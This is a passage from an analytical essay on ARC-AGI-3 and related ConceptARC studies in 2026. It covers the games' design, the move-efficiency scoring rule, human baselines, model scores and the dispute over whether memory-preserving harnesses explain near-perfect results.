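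People do that too, but Beger and colleagues did not measure how often. They checked only that at least one team member could solve the ordinary version of each new task, and they mostly ran the models at low effort. Their results show that counting correct grids still overstates how well newer models can use a rule, but they do not show that people would do better on the same five exercises.

In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, including Beger and Yi, returned to the original 16 concepts in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that builds puzzles by combining a scene, a way of choosing objects, and an action to perform on those objects. They used it to make 1,600 new tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, and reviewed every task by hand. They tested only models that anyone can download, so that others could repeat the work, and did not ask the models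 to state their rules.

The best of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of tasks, but all ten on only 23%. A model would produce this pattern if it used a shortcut that works for some grids, or if it had the right rule but made mistakes applying it. Even at 95% accuracy per grid, independent mistakes would lead to at least one wrong grid out of ten in 40% of tasks. The paper has no human scores for comparison.

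The models did best on tasks about position, such as finding the centre, and worst on ordering, counting, and telling same from different. Counting had been one of o3's strengths in the earlier study. The researchers suggest that their counting tasks may be harder because the solver has to draw the count as coloured stripes over the original picture.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal activations after it had read the demonstrations. Tasks that call for the same action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, tended to produce similar activations even when the puzzles looked quite different. At the layer where this was clearest, two tasks with the same action had more similar activations than two with different actions 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Matching the tasks for visual similarity barely lowered the figure. When tasks were grouped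 by ConceptARC's own concepts instead, it was 64.5%.

This is the best evidence in these studies that language models form abstractions that carry over from one puzzle to another, though not quite the abstractions the designers intended. It does not show that the model uses these patterns when it answers. Testing that would require altering the patterns and seeing whether the answers change.

The original study sorted the models' rules by hand and compared them with people's. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on the models that came close to saturating ARC-AGI-2, so it is unknown whether the gap in intended rules between models and people has narrowed since o3.

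### Mitchell in 2026

Mitchell reported the ConceptARC image results, which favour the models, alongside the others, and she never claimed that the experiments showed models to be incapable of abstraction. In her NeurIPS post she complained that researchers who publish deflating explanations get called "AI skeptics" or "AI deniers" and are told that their results don't matter because AI is improving so fast. She is right that a forecast cannot refute a measurement, but results from older models are weak evidence about newer ones until somebody repeats the experiments on the newer models.

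In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review on 8 June 2026, Mitchell argues more broadly that benchmark scores rarely predict what an AI system can do in the real world. She grants that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing scientific problems. "Jagged" refers to systems that do very well on some problems but fail on similar ones. Mitchell (2026) explains in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that the journal chose the title. She had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence", which is closer to the essay's tone.

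One of her reasons, also raised in the ConceptARC work, is that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. Her example is a 2018 neural network that judged skin lesions partly by whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one. The essay does not mention ARC. She bases the claim that models break down when a problem changes slightly on an Apple study that added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, and she illustrates contamination with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Mitchell writes that the odd failures "have not gone away" as the systems have progressed, but she cites no experiment on a 2026 model to support this.

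She also writes that the unevenness arguably comes from the intrinsic limits of language models, which learn by predicting text and have no body, curiosity or stake in what happens. Her own group's ConceptARC studies measure how models handle rules at a given moment, so they cannot determine whether the failures come from learning through text or from something that further training would fix.

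## ARC-AGI-3 launches: the games, the scoring rule and the reactions, March to June 2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, a month after Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The test consists of 135 small games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Greg Kamradt had explained the change of format to Scientific American in July 2025, saying that a benchmark in which a system gives a single answer to each question cannot test whether it can plan, explore or work out what the goal is.

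### A game as the player meets it

In each game, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and a list of the controls that work. These can include five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. The picture changes only when the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go".

One public game, ar25, is about mirrored movement. The invented example below uses the same idea on a screen one row high. In it, 0 is an empty cell, 2 is red, 8 is blue, 5 is grey and 4 is yellow.

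```
LEVEL 1
Start            4 0 2 0 5 0 8 0 4
Press key 1      4 2 0 0 5 0 0 8 4
Press key 1      2 0 0 0 5 0 0 0 8     level complete

LEVEL 2
Start            0 4 2 5 8 0 0 4 0
Press key 1      0 2 0 5 0 8 0 4 0
Press key 2      0 2 0 0 5 0 0 8 0     level complete
```

In level 1, key 1 moves the red cell to the left, and the blue cell, its reflection in the grey line, moves to the right. The level ends when the two cover the yellow cells. In level 2, the yellow cells are no longer equally far from the grey line, so key 1 alone can't move both cells onto them, and the player has to discover a new mechanic, which is that key 2 moves the line. A player who thought the aim of level 1 was to push the red and blue cells to the edges would have won that level despite being wrong, but would get stuck in level 2.

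The real games have at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. Most games take people a few minutes.

In its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize names four abilities that the games test. Exploration means getting information by acting, such as pressing key 2 to see what happens. Modelling means turning observations into rules that predict what comes next, such as the rule that blue mirrors red. Goal-setting means deciding what to aim for without being told, here by guessing that the yellow cells are destinations. Planning means choosing moves that reach the goal and revising them when something unexpected happens. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tested modelling but gave the solver all the information it needed at the start.

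ARC Prize set up its own game studio and required every game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. To check that two games differed, the team asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. It also ran random players for up to a million moves to make sure that the later levels could not be won by chance. Opening levels can be easier to win this way, and random play wins the first level of the public game ls20 once in 355 tries.

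Twenty-five of the ARC-AGI-3 games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55 semi-private games and keeps the last 55 for its competition. It had matched the public and hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-2 for difficulty, and later concluded that models had benefited from practice on similar puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, it made the hidden games harder than the public ones, with mostly different mechanics.

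### How the score works

The score compares how many moves a system and a person need. Only moves that reach the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. For a level that people finish in *h* moves and the agent finishes in *a* moves, the technical paper gives this rule:

```
level score  =  min(1.15, h / a)²       (0 if the agent never finishes)

game score   =  the smaller of
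                (a)  sum of (level number × level score)
                     ÷ sum of all level numbers
                (b)  sum of the finished levels' numbers
                     ÷ sum of all level numbers

total score  =  average of all game scores
```

The rule does square the ratio. ARC Prize adapted the rule from a measure used in robot navigation and added the square to penalize trial and error. Without the square, an agent that needed twice as many moves as a person would keep half the marks. Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game. Part (b) stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very fast.

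The formula as printed caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level to score 132%. The paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give the maximum as 115%. The difference affects only how far a fast level can make up for a slow one, since no game can score above 100%.

Suppose an agent finishes all six levels of a game but takes twice as many moves as the human on each one. It scores (1/2)², or 25%, on every level. Each level is weighted by its number, and the weights add up to 21, so the game score is 21 × 0.25 ÷ 21, which is also 25%. If the agent did the same in every game, its total score would be 25%, even though it had won them all. The next table compares this agent with others.

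| What the agent does in a six-level game | Game score |
|---|---|
| Finishes every level with 1.2 times the human's moves | 69.4% |
| Finishes every level with twice the human's moves | 25.0% |
| Finishes the first five levels at the human's pace, then gets stuck | 71.4% |
| Finishes the first three levels at the human's pace, then gets stuck | 28.6% |
| Finishes only the first level, at the human's pace | 4.8% |
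| Finishes only the first level, with five times the human's moves | 0.2% |

An agent that wins the whole game at half the human's pace therefore scores less than one that gets stuck halfway through.

Descriptions of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it. At launch it was the second-fastest first-time player, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* correctly reported. On 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline became the median player, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%. If five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 42 and 60 moves, the baseline is now 30 instead of 24, and an agent that takes 60 moves scores 25% instead of 16%. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. The median covers only people who finished the level, so it describes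 a typical successful player.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. First, in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could put the best possible count out of reach, and the baseline was so tight that this luck could dominate the score. Second, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on all but one level still scored below 100%.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that needed more moves would earn less than 4% on that level anyway. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent stopped on the first level also loses its chance at the later ones, which count for more.

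### What people scored

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco, with sessions and pay similar to those for ARC-AGI-2. The paper lists 486 participants, and the later data release lists 458. Nobody could play a game twice. ARC Prize chose 135 of 414 candidate games for the test, admitting only those that at least two people had completed in full.

The announcement's claim that "Humans score 100%" follows from that selection rule, much as it had on ARC-AGI-2, and does not describe a typical person. In the results ARC Prize has published for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder than the public ones.

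The same data give a rough estimate of an ordinary player's score. Five public games had exactly ten players each, and ARC Prize shows how many levels each player finished. Even if every player had matched the baseline on every completed level, the average score would have been 67%, ranging from 44% on ka59 to 100% on r11l. The true average must be lower, because some people who finish a level take longer than the median. An ordinary person would therefore score well below 100%, but many times higher than any model did at launch.

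### From the preview to the launch scores

ARC Prize had shown three of the games in July 2025. Kamradt told Scientific American at the time that no AI had beaten a single level in the foundation's internal tests. In the 30-day competition that followed, ARC Prize ran eight entries on three hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports the results.

The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. Its lead developer, Dries Smit, had trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, so the program could try those first. It finished 18 levels but used 255,964 moves. ARC Prize admitted some of the preview games had been too easy to beat by random search. Fluxonian, which combined a language model with a purpose-built programming language, finished only five levels but scored 8.04%. Blind Squirrel, a search program, finished 13 levels but used about nine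 times as many moves as Fluxonian and scored 6.71%. ARC Prize still gave Blind Squirrel second place.

At the launch in March, all four leading commercial models scored below 1% on the semi-private games. The table also gives the scores ARC Prize listed in April, after it changed the scoring rule, and the scores of two newer models it tested later.

| Model | March score | April score or later | Cost of the March run |
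|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% | $2,200 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.26% | 0.20% | $5,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.25% | 0.50% | $8,900 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% | $3,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0.18% | – |

The order of the models means little. Opus 4.6 went from third to first between March and April. GPT-5.4's score fell, although the new rule can only raise the score of a given run, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the runs. Opus 4.7 scored 0.32 points lower than the model it replaced, but completing the opening level of just four of the 55 games at human pace would add more than that.

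Opus 4.6 had little success despite costing about $160 per game. ARC Prize's human participants received about $130 for a session and tried about nine games each, or roughly $14 per game before bonuses.

### What 160 replays showed

A recorded game shows what a player tried, which the old grid puzzles could not. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models on the public games. ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. It found three common failures.

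The most frequent failure was identifying what a control does without working out what it is for. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the top left corner. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container, and by its sixth it had found that another key applied the paint. It never used the two together, and it scored zero.

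The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. In ls20, the player carries a symbol across a map and has to transform it until it matches another object. GPT-5.5 treated this as Breakout, and it too scored zero. The prompt may encourage such guesses because it begins by telling the model that it is playing a game, but ARC Prize gave people the same prompt.

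A model could also win a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character, because the level could be won despite that mistake. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never solved it. Opus scored 2.04% on the game. The first of the seven levels carries 1/28 of the weight, so this score implies a human baseline of about 28 moves for that level, only about nine fewer than Opus took.

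The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory, often a false one, and confidently acted on it. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to name the right one, but did not commit to it. On ar25, for example, it recognised the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The replays are better evidence about these models than the scores are, because they separate a failure to notice something from a failure to use it. But ARC Prize doesn't report how often each failure occurred, and because GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the official test, the team had to study it in a special mode that prompts it for more explicit explanations. ARC Prize also didn't look for the same mistakes in people, although it had move-by-move records of them playing the same games. It might well have found some on ka59, where three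 of the ten people never finished the first level and two others stopped after it, as Opus did.

### How people read the launch

Much of the press treated the scores as a judgment on AI in general. In *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, published the day after the launch, Harvey (2026) compared the games to opening a new app and working it out within two minutes, and wrote that AI can't do that "at all". The headline *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmark Shows Top AI Models Fail at General Reasoning* made a similarly broad claim.

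Harvey got some of the facts wrong. He wrote that all the human testers had solved every game on their first try, but people finished fewer than half of their attempts at the public games. He also wrote that ARC Prize had excluded models with extended thinking, but the leaderboard included GPT-5.4 at high effort and Opus 4.6 at its maximum. The Decoder was more careful and warned readers that the 100% human score and the machine scores are not on the same scale.

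"At all" is also too strong. In the replays, Opus worked out the mirrored movement in ar25 by its fourth move, and in the second level it discovered at move 227 that it could move the mirror line. Opus was learning in an unfamiliar setting, though slowly, and it soon lost its way again. The scores support the narrower claim that the leading models of spring 2026 seldom got beyond the opening levels when ARC Prize tested them in this way.

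Harvey expected models to pass eventually. He thought the real question was whether training today's kind of model on huge datasets could ever produce adaptability, and he predicted that the models which passed the test would be "a different kind of smart". In support he cited Saining Xie, a professor at New York University, who had called language models "anti-Bitter Lesson" because they learn from what people have written instead of from raw experience. The Bitter Lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that methods which rely on computation and learning end up beating those that rely on human knowledge. Xie's argument is about how the models are made, so a low score on a set of games adds little to it.

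QOSHE's *This new benchmark could expose AI's biggest weakness* (2026) reproduces part of an interview François Chollet gave to Fast Company. He said that when a child can do something that stumps the most advanced AI, it is a "big red flashing light" that something important is missing. He was talking about the early ARC puzzles. The remark also fits the new games, though it has less force for games that most of the adults who tried them did not finish.

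Chollet argued on X, according to The Decoder, that people can hold only two positions. Either they think AGI is possible, in which case a true AGI will eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can, or they think AI will always be an automation tool that needs human help with every new task. He treats solving the test as necessary for AGI but doesn't say it would be sufficient. He also leaves out the possibility that a system well short of AGI might solve the games. The Fast Company article went further and suggested that a high score could itself be evidence of AGI.

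ARC Prize made its strongest claim about the models in the technical paper, which takes up Mike Knoop's December 2025 argument about the limits of reasoning models and adds that they "remain bound to task-specific training". That would explain the near-zero scores on unfamiliar games, but so would a test setup that got in the way of models able to learn the games.

Two of the best-known critics, Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell, appear not to have commented on the launch scores. Marcus's earliest comment on the test seems to be *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), written in September after a model had done well. Mitchell did not use the scores in her June essay.

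### The objections, and what ARC Prize answered

A single score that combines progress and speed doesn't show how far a system got. A total of about 0.2% could come from a model that finished the first level of every game using five times as many moves as the human, or from one that finished the first level of only two games at human pace. The first model would have learned a little about every game, while the second would have learned almost nothing about most of them. ARC Prize's guide to the scores describes anything from 1% to 99% as a mixture of levels completed and efficiency. After the preview, ARC Prize promised to separate games completed, levels completed and score more clearly, but the paper's table of launch results gives only the score.

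Better reporting would probably have made little difference in the spring. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored zero on some public games, which means they did not finish even the easy first level. The objection matters more for higher scores, because a player can score 25% either by finishing the game slowly or by playing fast and getting stuck.

A forum user called momom2 attacked the scoring rule, writing that it was "basically p-hacking" to contrast 100% for people with under 1% for AI, because ARC Prize had chosen a measure that guaranteed high human scores and punished anything less. P-hacking means trying out analyses until one gives a significant result. Nothing suggests that ARC Prize did that, and it published its rule and its reasons. But momom2 was right that the 100% is not an average of what people scored. The further charge, that the measure comes close to testing only whether a system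 matches the best human, is exaggerated. An agent that needs 20% more moves than the baseline still scores 69%, and since April the baseline has been the median.

That change in April was a partial concession, although ARC Prize presented it as a response to what it had seen in nearly a million games. ARC Prize estimated that scores would rise by about half a percentage point, which is more than any of the four models had scored in March. It kept the square and the cut-off at five times the baseline.

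The most consequential objection was that the setup handicapped the models. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and presented each frame as text rather than as a picture. Between turns, a model kept only what it had written in its reply, so any hidden reasoning was lost by the next move. A person can keep the whole game in mind without taking notes. Some failures in the replays, such as GPT-5.5 reopening questions it had already answered, look like the result of poor memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) later supported this objection with measurements.

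ARC Prize replied that people and machines got the same information and that neither had an advantage. Both did get the same instructions, but they did not have equal memory or eyesight. ARC Prize's better argument was that developers who know the games can build a harness that contains the strategy, and the score then measures the developers' intelligence. Chollet made the same point on X, arguing that if ordinary people can play without preparation or special help, a general intelligence should be able to as well.

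This is a good reason to ban a harness written for these games, but a weaker reason to withhold general aids such as a longer memory, which would be just as useful for any other long task. ARC Prize allowed companies to use any tools behind their own interface because it could not see those tools. So whether an aid counted as part of the model or as outside help depended partly on where the company had put it.

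The paper also offers as evidence a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that the text format wasn't the obstacle and that hand-built strategies don't carry over to unseen games. The first conclusion is sound, but the second is doubtful. The paper doesn't list tr87 among the three games that the researchers built their harnesses on, so the Duke harness apparently worked on a game that the harness's makers had not seen. And bp35, where the harness failed, is the public game that people finished least often.

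Harvey also reports a complaint from an X user called scaling01, who argued that ARC Prize had designed its method to produce low scores. In one sense ARC Prize says so openly. The paper describes the purpose of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, so low scores at launch were to be expected, as they had been on ARC-AGI-2. The gap is still real, since several people out of ten could usually finish a game that the best models could barely start.

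ARC Prize also said in advance that it would count a score from a general model that nobody had specially prepared for the test. Systems with a harness made for the games went on a separate community leaderboard, and the paper warns against reading their scores as progress towards AGI. ARC Prize still expected companies to build the best outside techniques into their models, as they had done with step-by-step prompting.

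## How ARC-AGI-3 scores rose, and the dispute over the harness, 2026

The best score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games rose from under 1% in spring 2026 to 99.9% in early September. Newer models account for part of the rise, and the rest came from a second official setup that lets a model remember more between moves. Published figures also mix the public games with the harder semi-private ones, so the table lists the setup and games for each score.

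| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | Semi-private | 1.5% | ARC Prize |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% | ARC Prize |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% | ARC Prize |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with more memory | Public | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | NVIDIA's agent software | Public | 85.1% | NVIDIA |
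| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, high effort | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | Semi-private | 49.8% | ARC Prize |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 97.5% | ARC Prize |
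| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% | ARC Prize |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% | ARC Prize |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private | 81.2% | ARC Prize |

The earliest gains are hard to interpret because ARC Prize changed its prompt around the time it tested Opus 4.8. In the new prompt, it explicitly invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of the rise from Opus 4.7's 0.18% to Opus 4.8's 1.5% may therefore come from the new prompt.

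GPT-5.6 Sol then scored five times as high as Opus 4.8. The Algorithmic Bridge described the result as very high for a model but very low compared with people, and raised the possibility that it would seem minor once models had better memories.

Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it also completed five public games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize attributed the results to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize saw the model translate games into algebra and write equations for reflections, which no earlier model had done. Opus 5 might have scored higher at maximum effort, but ARC Prize had time to test it only at high effort.

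### What a model loses between moves

A language model keeps no information between requests, so with every move the harness has to resend any game history the model will use. The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what they send.

| Earlier material | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| The model's hidden reasoning | Discards it after every move | Keeps it between requests |
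| Notes in the model's visible replies | Sends them again | Sends them again, or a summary |
| Past moves and screens | Drops the oldest once the history gets too long | Compresses a long history into a summary |

The mirror game from the previous section illustrates the first row. Suppose a model works out in its hidden reasoning that key 1 moves red to the left and blue to the right, and that two more presses will finish the level. If its visible reply contains only the key press, the next request will include that press and the new screen but not the rule or the plan, so the model has to work out both again. It can avoid this by writing "key 1: red left, blue right, two more presses" in its reply. A model's score in the Standard harness therefore depends partly on how well it records its reasoning in its replies.

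The third row matters in longer games because in July the Standard harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 screens fit at one character per cell. A typical successful player needs about 28 moves for just the first of ka59's seven levels. By the middle of such a game, the history no longer includes the moves from which the model learned the controls.

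### OpenAI's two settings

Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In the replays, the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress. They rebuilt the harness around OpenAI's newer programming interface and turned on two settings, one that keeps the hidden reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old history instead of deleting it.

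On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. With its reasoning retained, it spent less time thinking before each move because it didn't have to work out the game again, and it stuck to a strategy for longer. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

OpenAI concluded that the harness caused much of the model's confusion. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and it uses the two settings in both ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The Standard harness therefore tested the model in conditions that it had not been trained for and that few customers would encounter.

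The experiment supports this, but GPT-5.6 Sol with both settings on still scored about ten points below the estimated average for human testers. Bigio and Sanders put that average at 48% on the public games, based on ARC Prize's game logs.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that companies can be compared fairly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* suggested that ARC Prize may have tested the OpenAI model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the July comparison between the two companies was less fair than ARC Prize intended. OpenAI's 38.3% does not show which model was better either, because it came from the easier public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private ones.

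### Agents built for the public games

Outside developers had been building much more elaborate harnesses since the spring. One of the first came from Symbolica, an AI company whose agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A commenter on the forum Hacker News called its result essentially useless for comparison because nobody had run the agent on the hidden games. Another asked why that mattered, arguing that everyone uses a harness anyway and that finding the best one is worthwhile in itself.

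*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reported a far bigger effect than OpenAI had. A single agent worked on each game for up to two hours. It built a model of how the game worked and stored what it learned in a memory system. It stated a prediction with every batch of moves to test its current model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this software.

On the same set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the Standard harness, 38.3% when it could remember its own reasoning, and 85.1% when the software also organised its experiments. The first 25-point gain came from a general memory aid that contains no advice on how to play. The other 47 points came with a procedure for exploring unknown games, which is closer to supplying the skill ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test.

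Outsiders have little choice but to report public scores, because ARC Prize does not release either hidden set for general academic use (*Schema*, 2026). *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists Symbolica's agent and AVO, another NVIDIA system, among those whose makers reported their own results on public games, played with internet access and no time limit.

Some of these results also leave out the moves a system made while learning the game. *Kepler* (2026) describes a system that explores, makes a final attempt, and then replays that attempt to produce the official scorecard. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 30 moves, and a system explores for 300 moves before it finds a solution that takes 25. The replay would get the maximum score for the level. If the 300 exploratory moves also counted, the score would be under 1%.

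*Kepler* proposes publishing the traces of each run, because readers can't tell from a self-reported score whether a system derived a solution or looked it up. It also suggests an optional track for first attempts, scores at a fixed budget, and headline results based on the hidden games. Without such checks, near-perfect public scores show only that software and model together can eventually master 25 known games. For example, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95%, presumably on the public games, since those are open to outsiders.

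### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

Five weeks after OpenAI's report, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both setups on the semi-private games, so the evidence on memory no longer came only from OpenAI, whose model stood to gain. ARC Prize also announced that it would publish both kinds of score from then on, which was a substantial concession. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results and the approximate cost of each run of 55 games.

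| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

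Reasoning effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness but barely changed them in the Provider Adapter. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points higher than its best result in the Standard harness.

If "none" really switches hidden reasoning off, the adapter had little of it to keep in that run, and most of the 61-point gain over the Standard harness would have come from the adapter's other feature, better handling of a long history. OpenAI stresses lost reasoning in its article, but losing track of the game may have lowered Astra's score as much.

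Oddly, Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A possible explanation is that a model without hidden reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps for the next move, while a model at low effort does some of its reasoning in hidden text that the harness discards. ARC Prize does not discuss the reversal, and it could have another cause.

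Runs at higher effort usually cost less, because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves and so fewer requests. But the run that scored 99.9% still cost about $342 per game, more than twenty times what ARC Prize had paid its human testers.

Astra was also efficient by the measure the test was built around. At maximum effort in the adapter, it used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they won.

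Astra's notes help explain how it reached 62.7% with so little memory. It invented a compact shorthand for each game and recorded where objects were, what the controls did and which steps remained. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Other models had done something similar, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

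ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that lets a model write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, deal with combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of model and tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### Whether the score came from the harness

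Ana Maria Constantin, a journalist at The Next Web, made the critics' case in the headline of her 2026 article, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. She noted that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score, while the same model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's own software. Both runs used the same weights, so the 37-point difference between the model's best scores must be due to the harness.

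The other 62.7 points did not necessarily come from the adapter. It contains no information about the games. It returns the model's own earlier reasoning and a summary of what happened, and the model still has to discover the rules, guess the goal and plan the moves. Memory achieved much less for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% on the easier public games with its reasoning retained and its history summarised. Astra scored 99.9% on the harder games with the same two aids. OpenAI tested Sol and ARC Prize tested Astra, so the software may have differed in detail, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

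OpenAI's argument is stronger after the September results than it was in July. If a model finishes nearly every hidden game when it can remember them, it has the ability to work them out, and a score of 62.7% understates that ability. The adapter also makes the test conditions closer to those for people, who could remember their earlier thoughts as they played.

ARC Prize had a different reason for keeping the Standard harness. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games even in those conditions, by deciding for itself what to write down. That is a reasonable requirement for a general intelligence, and Astra did not meet it. But it goes beyond the four abilities ARC Prize says the games measure, and a system could fail it and still be good at all four: exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning.

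Many reports on Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin pointed out that the scores came from different tests, and acknowledged that The Next Web had printed the comparison too. Both the model and the harness differed, so the comparison cannot show how much either contributed to the gap.

| Model | Standard harness, semi-private games | With reasoning kept and history summarised |
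|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on public games only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9%, on semi-private games |

The valid comparison is between the scores in the first column, which rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months with the same kind of harness and the same hidden games. The newer model accounts for that 55-point rise, and the adapter added another 37 points. Even at low effort, Astra scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness.

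Memory helps a model more when the model has worked out more that is worth remembering, so the split between 55 and 37 is not a fixed division of credit. Memory added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games and 37 to Astra's on the hidden ones. The rise in the first column may have come from Astra understanding the games better, writing more useful notes, or both. Its shorthand suggests that note-taking played some part.

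### How later models compare

By December, three more models had joined the leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first to score 100% with a Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap between its scores of the three companies' models, with 97.5% in its adapter and 49.8% without it.

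These results show that memory was a problem for other companies' models as well as OpenAI's, and that the choice of harness affects how far apart the models appear to be. GPT-6 Astra beat Gemini 4 Argon by 13 points in the Standard harness but by only about two in the adapters, where the test is saturated. The Standard harness still separates the best models, but it now partly measures how well they perform without their memory.

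With only the notes it chose to keep, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, more than two and a half times Opus 5's July score at high effort. This result also weakens the claim that high scores depend on provider-specific help.

### The 2026 competition

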